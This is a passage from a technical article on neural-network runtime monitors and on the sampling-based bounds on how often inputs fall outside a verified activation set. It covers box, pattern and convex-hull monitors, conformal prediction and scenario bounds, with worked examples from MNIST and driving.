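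| Images | Tolerance | Alarms | Misclassified images among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 |
| MNIST | 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 |
| MNIST | 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Stop sign | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

For the stop sign, a tolerance of three removes most of the false alarms and misses only two of the errors caught by the strict monitor, though these numbers are very small. The MNIST results are less favourable. The network misclassified 119 digits, and the monitor caught 69 percent of them with no tolerance but only 16 percent with a tolerance of two. The paper emphasises that nearly a third of the alarms at that setting were real errors, but the monitor missed 100 of the 119 errors.

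Cheng and colleagues call the monitor sound because it raises an alarm only when the pattern is outside the stored collection. The per-input guarantee is a different property, that the output is acceptable whenever the monitor raises no alarm. It requires a sufficiency proof, which this monitor does not have.

Adding a tolerance also makes such a proof harder. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern has 40 neighbours at distance one and 780 at distance two, and the verifier would have to cover all of them. In the running example, "a on, b off" is sufficient, but a tolerance of one also admits "a off, b off", where both scores are zero.

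Boxes are faster to check than BDDs, and faster to build if clustering time is excluded. On the 40-neuron MNIST layer used for the boxes described earlier, Henzinger and colleagues needed 48 seconds to build a BDD monitor and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. The BDD ran out of memory on a full layer of 84 neurons.

### How far the set can grow

Enlarging S, whatever its shape, reduces the number of alarms. In one MNIST experiment with five known and five unfamiliar digits, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was enough to remove every false alarm. In another, they added the test images of known classes to the data used to build the boxes. This inevitably removed the false alarms, because the boxes then contained every image that could have caused one.

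Without a sufficiency proof, an engineer can keep enlarging S until the alarm rate is acceptable. A proof sets a limit. The running example shows how the two interact when the engineer adds the same margin on every side of the sampled box:

| Margin | Lower limit on a | Upper limit on b | Sufficient? | Permitted inputs that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes | 11.4% |
| 0.14 | 0.86 | 2.14 | Yes | 4.8% |
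| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | No | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | No | 0% |

The proof fails once the margin reaches 1/7 (about 0.143). As the first section showed, no box at layer 1 can cover the whole region and still be sufficient, but the slanted set does both.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) gives a more principled way to choose the margin. In tests on a laboratory race track, Cheng had found that small changes, such as in lighting, could make monitors raise false alarms at rates unacceptable for driving. Enlarging the sets with validation data did not solve the problem.

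Cheng's robust monitor is built in three steps:

1. For each training image, suppose that every input value can change by up to Δ. (The method can also apply the change at a hidden layer before the monitored one.)
2. Use a verifier's bounds to compute an interval that contains every value each monitored neuron could then take.
3. Build the monitor from these intervals instead of the recorded values. A box expands to include all of them. In an on/off pattern, a neuron that could be either on or off becomes optional.

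By construction, an input within Δ of a training image can never raise an alarm. Cheng also extends the method to patterns with more than two states per neuron, for example by dividing each neuron's range into four intervals.

On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62 to 0.125 percent of images. At ten images a second, that means a false alarm about every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which is still frequent for a car. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng describes this evaluation as preliminary and adds that some other monitors had no false alarms but rarely raised any alarm.

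When the changes apply to the input, a robust monitor also provides a partial coverage proof, because S contains every vector that an input within Δ of a training image can produce. If S is also sufficient, the network is provably correct on all those inputs, even without a monitor. In the running example, S is sufficient at Δ = 0.07, which gives the margin of 0.14 in the table, but not at Δ = 0.1, which gives a margin of 0.2. Cheng's method does not check sufficiency, so an engineer would have to check it separately and reduce Δ if the check failed.

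Some systems could instead carry out a small proof at run time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does this for neural certificates, which are trained functions meant to show that a controlled system stays safe. Its monitor observes the current state, computes a region containing every state the system could reach next, and checks the certificate's conditions there. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, this added little computation. The same idea might reduce unnecessary alarms for an interface set if a verifier could prove sufficiency for a small region around a new vector before the system had to act.

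### Monitors judged as novelty detectors

Most research on these monitors aims to identify abnormal data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes on/off patterns and boxes as ways to do this. Researchers usually test such monitors by measuring how often they flag unfamiliar images and wrongly flag ordinary ones. They do not prove that the accepted vectors lead to acceptable outputs.

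Azeem and colleagues compared a box monitor with a Gaussian monitor, which measures how far each neuron is from its average and raises an alarm when too many neurons are unusual. Both monitored a network trained on MNIST. The researchers tuned them to detect colour photographs from CIFAR-10 while accepting at least 70 percent of ordinary digits. The table shows how often each raised an alarm:

| Images | Box monitor | Gaussian monitor |
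|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| Digits with random noise | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Digits altered to fool the network | 16.0% | 76.0% |
| Japanese characters | 1.0% | 91.0% |
| Colour photographs | 0% | 99.0% |

The box monitor flagged ordinary digits more often than photographs, so it was useless for this task. Neither monitor could distinguish noisy digits from ordinary ones. These results depend heavily on tuning. When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the box monitor did better than the others on noisy digits and most other distorted ones. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches.

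A monitor can be a poor novelty detector and still support a valid guarantee. If a photograph produces a vector in a proved set S, the network's output is in P, as the theorem requires, even though that output is a digit and therefore meaningless for a photograph. A monitor could also detect every photograph and still accept an image of a digit for which the network's output is unacceptable.

Engineers also have to choose an alarm threshold without knowing which unusual inputs will occur. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds of monitor, including boxes, on six networks and nine threats, such as blurred images, unfamiliar objects and deliberate attacks. They counted an alarm as correct if the network's answer was wrong, whether or not the image was unusual. The monitors worked best when the researchers set the threshold using examples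 of the threat being tested. Adding examples of the other eight threats did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations may not reflect how well monitors perform against unknown threats.

A sufficiency proof avoids part of this problem because it limits the size of S without needing examples of any threat, but it does not ensure that the resulting alarm rate is acceptable.

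Newer box monitors are moving further from the yes-or-no answer that the per-input guarantee depends on. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Bahi Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) count how many monitored values fall outside each box for the predicted class and use the lowest count as a score, so an engineer can choose how high the score must be to raise an alarm. They consider the original monitor's yes-or-no answer a limitation because it makes comparison with other detectors difficult.

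If a monitor for the running example accepted vectors with one neuron outside its interval, it would accept a = 2 and b = 20, for which the network predicts the wrong class. Only a score of zero, which means the vector is inside a box, could count as membership of a proved S. Even then, the proof would be harder than for an ordinary box, because Bahi Yahiaoui and colleagues monitor summaries of the convolutional layers, such as the share of positions where a feature is active. Many hidden-layer vectors have the same summary, and the verifier would have to show that all of them lead to acceptable outputs.

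## Estimating from samples how often inputs miss the set

The miss probability is the chance that an input x, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, produces a cut-layer vector g(x) outside S. It is how often a runtime monitor will raise an alarm, and in a system without a monitor it limits how often an input falls outside the proof's coverage. An engineer can use samples to bound it before deployment, without formally defining the permitted inputs or analyzing the early layers. The samples must be independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in use, and the correct formula depends on whether the engineer chose S before or after seeing them.

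### A fixed set and fresh samples

Suppose S is already fixed and n fresh inputs all land inside it. If the miss probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is below δ whenever p is greater than 1 − δ^(1/n). An engineer who sees no misses can therefore report

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − δ, which means that a set with a larger miss probability would pass the test less than a share δ of the time.

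For n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.0009. At 30 independent frames a second, that allows one miss roughly every 36 seconds. The bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n, so lowering it to one miss an hour would take about 500,000 samples. In real video, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 5,000 consecutive frames, which last less than three minutes, contain much less information than 5,000 frames from separate drives.

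In the running example, the first sampled box misses 11.4 percent of inputs spread evenly over the permitted region. Twenty fresh inputs would all land inside the box 9 percent of the time, and reducing that chance to 1 percent takes 38 inputs.

If k of the n samples miss, the bound becomes the largest miss rate p for which the probability of k or fewer misses is at least δ. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) call this the holdout method in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. Five misses in 5,000 samples, an observed rate of 0.1 percent, give a bound of 0.26 percent at 99 percent confidence.

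An engineer can also test several candidate sets on the same fresh sample by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, this only doubles the bound for a set with no misses.

### Why the fitting data cannot be the test data

A set built from a sample contains that sample by construction, so all n samples will land inside it whatever the miss probability is. For example, suppose S consists of exactly the 5,000 recorded vectors. If activations vary continuously, a new input will almost never reproduce one of them, so the miss probability is 1, but the formula would still give 0.0009.

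The network's training data causes a similar problem even when S is fixed, because training adjusted the weights to those inputs. Their activations may be more tightly grouped than those of new inputs.

The two remedies are to hold back some data for the test or to use a bound that accounts for the fitting. Such a bound depends on the shape of S.

### The bound for a fitted box

Take n recorded vectors with d coordinates and draw the smallest box around them. To find the chance that a new vector falls outside, consider all n + 1 vectors together. The new one is outside exactly when, for some neuron, its value is lower than all the others or higher than all the others. Each neuron has at most one such lowest vector and one such highest vector, so at most 2d of the n + 1 vectors can be outside the box drawn around the rest. The vectors are independent draws from one distribution, so each is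 equally likely to be the new one. The expected miss probability is therefore at most

2d/(n + 1)

With 50 neurons and 5,000 samples, the bound is about 2 percent. It holds for any distribution and any dependence between neurons. For ReLU layers the true figure is often nearer half the bound, because once a neuron has output zero on a recorded input, its lower limit is zero and no new value can fall below it.

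The same argument works for an on/off pattern that fixes every neuron whose state was the same for all n samples. Each neuron can have at most one odd vector out, so the bound is d/(n + 1). It can be very loose. Geng and colleagues' pattern for the digit 0 at δ = 1.00 came from about 5,900 images and 1,024 neurons, which gives 17 percent, whereas only 1.3 percent of test images broke the pattern. (Strictly, the bound doesn't apply there, because the network was trained on those images.)

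### The convex hull and Efron's identity

Counting also gives the miss probability of a convex hull. A new vector falls outside the hull of n others exactly when it is a corner, or vertex, of the hull of all n + 1. By symmetry,

expected miss probability = (expected number of vertices among n + 1 vectors)/(n + 1)

Bradley Efron published this identity in 1965. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) uses the same symmetry to explain it for points drawn uniformly from a convex body, and *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) notes that it holds much more generally.

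In the running example, which is small enough to check, inputs spread evenly over the permitted region produce layer 1 vectors spread evenly over a parallelogram. Four random points in a parallelogram are all vertices of their hull with probability 25/36, and otherwise one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. The expected number of vertices is therefore 4 × 25/36 + 3 × 11/36, or about 3.69. Dividing by 4, an average of 92 percent of new vectors fall outside the hull of three recorded ones.

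More data soon fixes this in two dimensions, but in many dimensions almost every point is a vertex unless the sample is enormous. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball. As the dimension d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull if the sample has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points. That threshold is about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and about 10¹³ for 100. The theorem describes a limit, so these numbers only indicate the scale.

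A box around 5,000 vectors in 50 dimensions misses at most about 2 percent of new vectors on average, while the convex hull of the same vectors may miss nearly all of them. The hull is better for proving sufficiency, but in a layer of realistic width it provides almost no useful coverage.

### Hulls of learned features

Activations are not spread evenly through a ball, and one might hope that they occupy a much simpler region. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

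| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The ImageNet hull used a million training images, so even that much data covers almost nothing at 30 features.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that the hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the data. They are answering the common objection that images vary in only a few underlying ways, so their activations lie near a curved surface of low dimension. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but every point on it lies outside the hull of the others, however many there are.

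In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) used an autoencoder to reduce the 128 activations in the last hidden layer of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers to a few coordinates. Four or eight coordinates were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull of the training data in those coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did.

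Other work measured how far outside the hull the test images are. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) finds that every test image falls outside the hull in a CIFAR-10 network with 64 features. But 78.3 percent of them are closer to the hull than to any decision boundary, and moving all the test images to the nearest point of the hull doesn't change the network's accuracy. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) argues that the distance is still not negligible. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) suggests that both sides are probably right, since a prediction can interpolate along the curved surface while extrapolating from the hull.

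This dispute is mainly about why networks generalise. Coverage depends only on whether the vector is in S, and the replies do not refute the original measurements of that. They do suggest better sets. An engineer could enlarge the hull, as *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes for optimisation problems that contain a learned model. Or S could be the region that the autoencoder reconstructs from a hull in the compressed coordinates, plus an allowance for reconstruction error, though a verifier would then have to analyse the autoencoder's second half as well.

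Neither idea makes sufficiency easy. The hull in the CIFAR-10 study surrounds training images of all ten classes, so being inside it cannot guarantee any single class. A hull for one class would be smaller and miss at least as many images of that class.

### The scenario approach

The box bound of 2d/(n + 1) applies to the average over possible samples. The scenario approach gives a bound that holds with a stated confidence. It fits S by choosing q numbers that make the set as small as possible while still containing every sample. For a box, q = 2d and the numbers are its limits. If this optimisation problem is convex, only a few samples determine the solution, and the rest act much like new test samples.

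The theorem that Dietrich and colleagues use also lets the engineer discard k samples to make the set smaller, provided the final set excludes all of them. With confidence 1 − δ, the miss probability is at most ε if

C(k + q − 1, k) · Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, with i running from 0 to k + q − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For a box with 50 neurons, 5,000 samples, no discards and δ = 0.01, this gives ε of about 2.5 percent, slightly above the average bound of 2 percent.

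With q = 1 and no discards, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, the same bound as for a fixed set. An engineer can therefore fit the shape of a box on one part of the data, then use n fresh samples to choose a single margin for all its sides, without weakening the bound. If discarding five of 5,000 samples allows a smaller margin, the bound on the miss rate rises from 0.09 to 0.26 percent, the same as for a fixed set with five misses. The smaller set may be worth the weaker bound if a few outliers were preventing the sufficiency proof.

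### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also adjusts one number, a threshold on a score such as the margin by which the box would have to grow to include a vector. The engineer fits the box on one part of the data, computes the scores of m fresh calibration inputs, and enlarges the box by the ℓ-th smallest score. A new input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores, so the enlarged box contains its vector with probability at least ℓ/(m + 1).

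This probability is again an average. The share of new inputs covered varies from one calibration sample to another, following a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. This distribution gives the confidence that the share is at least any chosen level.

Calibration is based only on coverage, so it can enlarge S past the point where sufficiency fails. The sampled box in the running example reaches that point at a margin of 1/7, but calibrating for a miss probability of 1 percent would require a margin of about 0.28.

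Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, applied conformal prediction to networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. For each image, they ran the network on 4,000 randomly perturbed versions, reduced the number of dimensions of the outputs, and drew a convex hull around them. They then scored 8,000 calibration runs by how far their outputs were from the nearest points in the hull, and widened the hull by a box based on the second-largest score.

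The resulting set contains at least 99.9 percent of outputs, with 99.7 percent confidence. The confidence is 99.7 percent because, if the set missed 0.1 percent of outputs, 8,000 runs would produce eight misses on average, and the chance of seeing at most one would be 0.3 percent. For a street-scene network with 12.5 million parameters and 8.3 million output values, the procedure took 18 minutes on average. These sets contain output vectors, but the method needs only recorded vectors, so it would work the same way at a cut layer.

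Another small example had 60 hidden layers, two outputs and 200,000 calibration runs. The target was a miss probability of at most 100 in a million, and in a million new runs 12 outputs fell outside the set. Most of the difference between the target and the result comes from requiring high confidence that the target is met. With the third-largest score as the threshold, the average miss probability is 3 in 200,001, or about 15 in a million.

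The inputs in this example were 784-pixel images with each pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A handwritten digit has hundreds of nearly black pixels, but the chance that even 100 chosen pixels all fall below 0.1 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The guarantee is therefore accurate for visual noise but can't be used to estimate how often digits miss the set.

Dietrich and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated oscillator at extremely high confidence (δ = 10⁻⁹). With 1,500 fresh samples, the holdout bound averaged 2.26 percent and the conformal bound 2.80 percent. With 15,000, the averages were 0.73 and 0.84 percent. The conformal bound is looser because the method requires choosing the error level in advance and therefore has to allow for every number of misses the sample might contain. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for testing a given set and the scenario approach for fitting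 one.

### Sampled intervals inside a verifier

Bound-propagation verifiers such as CROWN compute a guaranteed interval for every hidden neuron. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces each of these intervals with the range between the smallest and largest values recorded on random inputs from the permitted region. The verifier then continues as usual. With a stated confidence of at least 99 percent, this method certified balls up to 3.62 times as wide as CROWN did, averaged over ten images per network.

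The two radii belong to different claims. CROWN's result holds for every input in the ball, while the basic version of the sampled method covers only a share R of them. The paper calculates that n samples give confidence 1 − Rⁿ that a neuron's interval covers this share. That is correct for one limit, but an interval has two, and the confidence should be

1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ

For R = 0.999 and 99 percent confidence, the correction raises the required sample from about 4,600 to about 6,600.

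To extend the claim to every input, Marzari and colleagues widen each interval by a margin estimated from the gaps between the most extreme recorded values. This relies on an assumption about how values become rarer near their limit. In the paper's toy network, the widened estimate of the largest output was 18.83, but the true maximum is 18.89. Passing the widened hidden intervals through CROWN gave a valid upper bound of 24.3. The verifier's over-approximation made up for the error in this case, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in others.

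### Chosen inputs, rare cases and changed conditions

Every bound in this section assumes that inputs are drawn at random from one distribution, so none of them applies to an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose S in the running example is the set with a ≥ 0.6 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 2.3a. This set is sufficient, but it misses a small part of the permitted region near (1, 0.4), which accounts for about one in 30,000 uniformly drawn inputs. Five thousand fresh samples would all land inside S 85 percent of the time. A verifier would find the missed part immediately, and someone searching for an input that the proof does not cover could find it too.

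A small miss probability also does not limit how far the missed vectors can be from S. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study this problem for systems that evolve over time, where the task is to estimate all the states a system can reach. They prove that, in the worst case, any method based on independent samples needs exponentially more of them as the dimension grows to get within a distance r of every reachable state. If the system does not stretch distances and r is a tenth of the starting set's radius, each extra dimension multiplies their lower bound on the number of samples by five. In their tests on a simulated robot arm, choosing the samples adversarially made the estimates more efficient, but they still got worse as the dimension grew.

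Even without an attacker, samples can miss rare situations. A situation that occurs in one input out of 10,000 has a 61 percent chance of being absent from 5,000 samples. The proof may matter most for images of, say, a flooded road, but S can exclude all of them and still meet a miss bound of 0.09 percent if they make up less than 0.09 percent of driving, or about three seconds an hour.

When the input distribution changes, the bound can grow by up to the largest factor by which any input becomes more common. Suppose 1 percent of the sampled images show rain and the car then moves to a place where half of them do. If rainy images look the same in both places, each is 50 times as common as before, and the bound rises from 0.09 percent to 4.6 percent. If the new distribution includes images that never occurred under the old one, no factor is large enough and there is no bound. In the running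 example, the first sampled box would miss essentially all inputs, instead of 11.4 percent, if every input had x1 between 1 and 1.2 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4.

Some versions of conformal prediction allow for a limited shift by requiring the guarantee to hold for every distribution close to the sampled one. Hashemi and colleagues expect this to have little downside in their setting but leave it to future work. The engineer would still have to decide how large a shift to allow, and couldn't determine that from the old sample.

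### Combining the bound with a sufficiency proof

If a verifier has proved sufficiency, an unacceptable output can occur only when the cut-layer vector misses S. So

Pr(f(x) ∉ P) ≤ Pr(g(x) ∉ S) ≤ ε

and the final claim is that a random input gets an acceptable output with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ in the sample. Any other gap in the argument adds its own term. In the Audi study, the characteriser's error γ would make the total ε + γ. If sufficiency has only been tested, as with the unproved patterns described earlier, the claim also needs a bound on bad outputs from inside S.

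For a single property, this combination gives no more than ordinary testing could. If n fresh inputs all land in a sufficient set S, their outputs are all acceptable, so applying the fixed-set formula directly to the outputs gives the same ε without any proof. Direct testing may even give a smaller ε, because many inputs outside S also produce acceptable outputs.

The proof becomes worthwhile when a monitor checks during operation whether activations fall in S. The bound ε then limits how often the monitor raises an alarm. If an attack or a change in conditions invalidates ε, the guarantee still holds for each input the monitor accepts. One coverage test is also enough for every property proved over the same S, so δ does not have to be divided among them.

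*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) divides the work similarly. It bounds a perception network's error with conformal prediction and covers the rest of the system with reachability analysis. The combined result therefore holds with high probability over random starting conditions and noise.

Even a low miss probability per input can allow many misses over a long period of use. A ten-minute drive at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames, so a miss probability of 0.0009 allows about 17 misses. An engineer would need about 8.3 million independent frames without a miss to show that a whole drive has at most a 1 percent chance of any miss. If each drive is treated as one sample, 459 drives without a miss give the same assurance. That is nearly the same amount of video, but only the drives have to be independent, which is far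 more realistic than assuming that the frames are.
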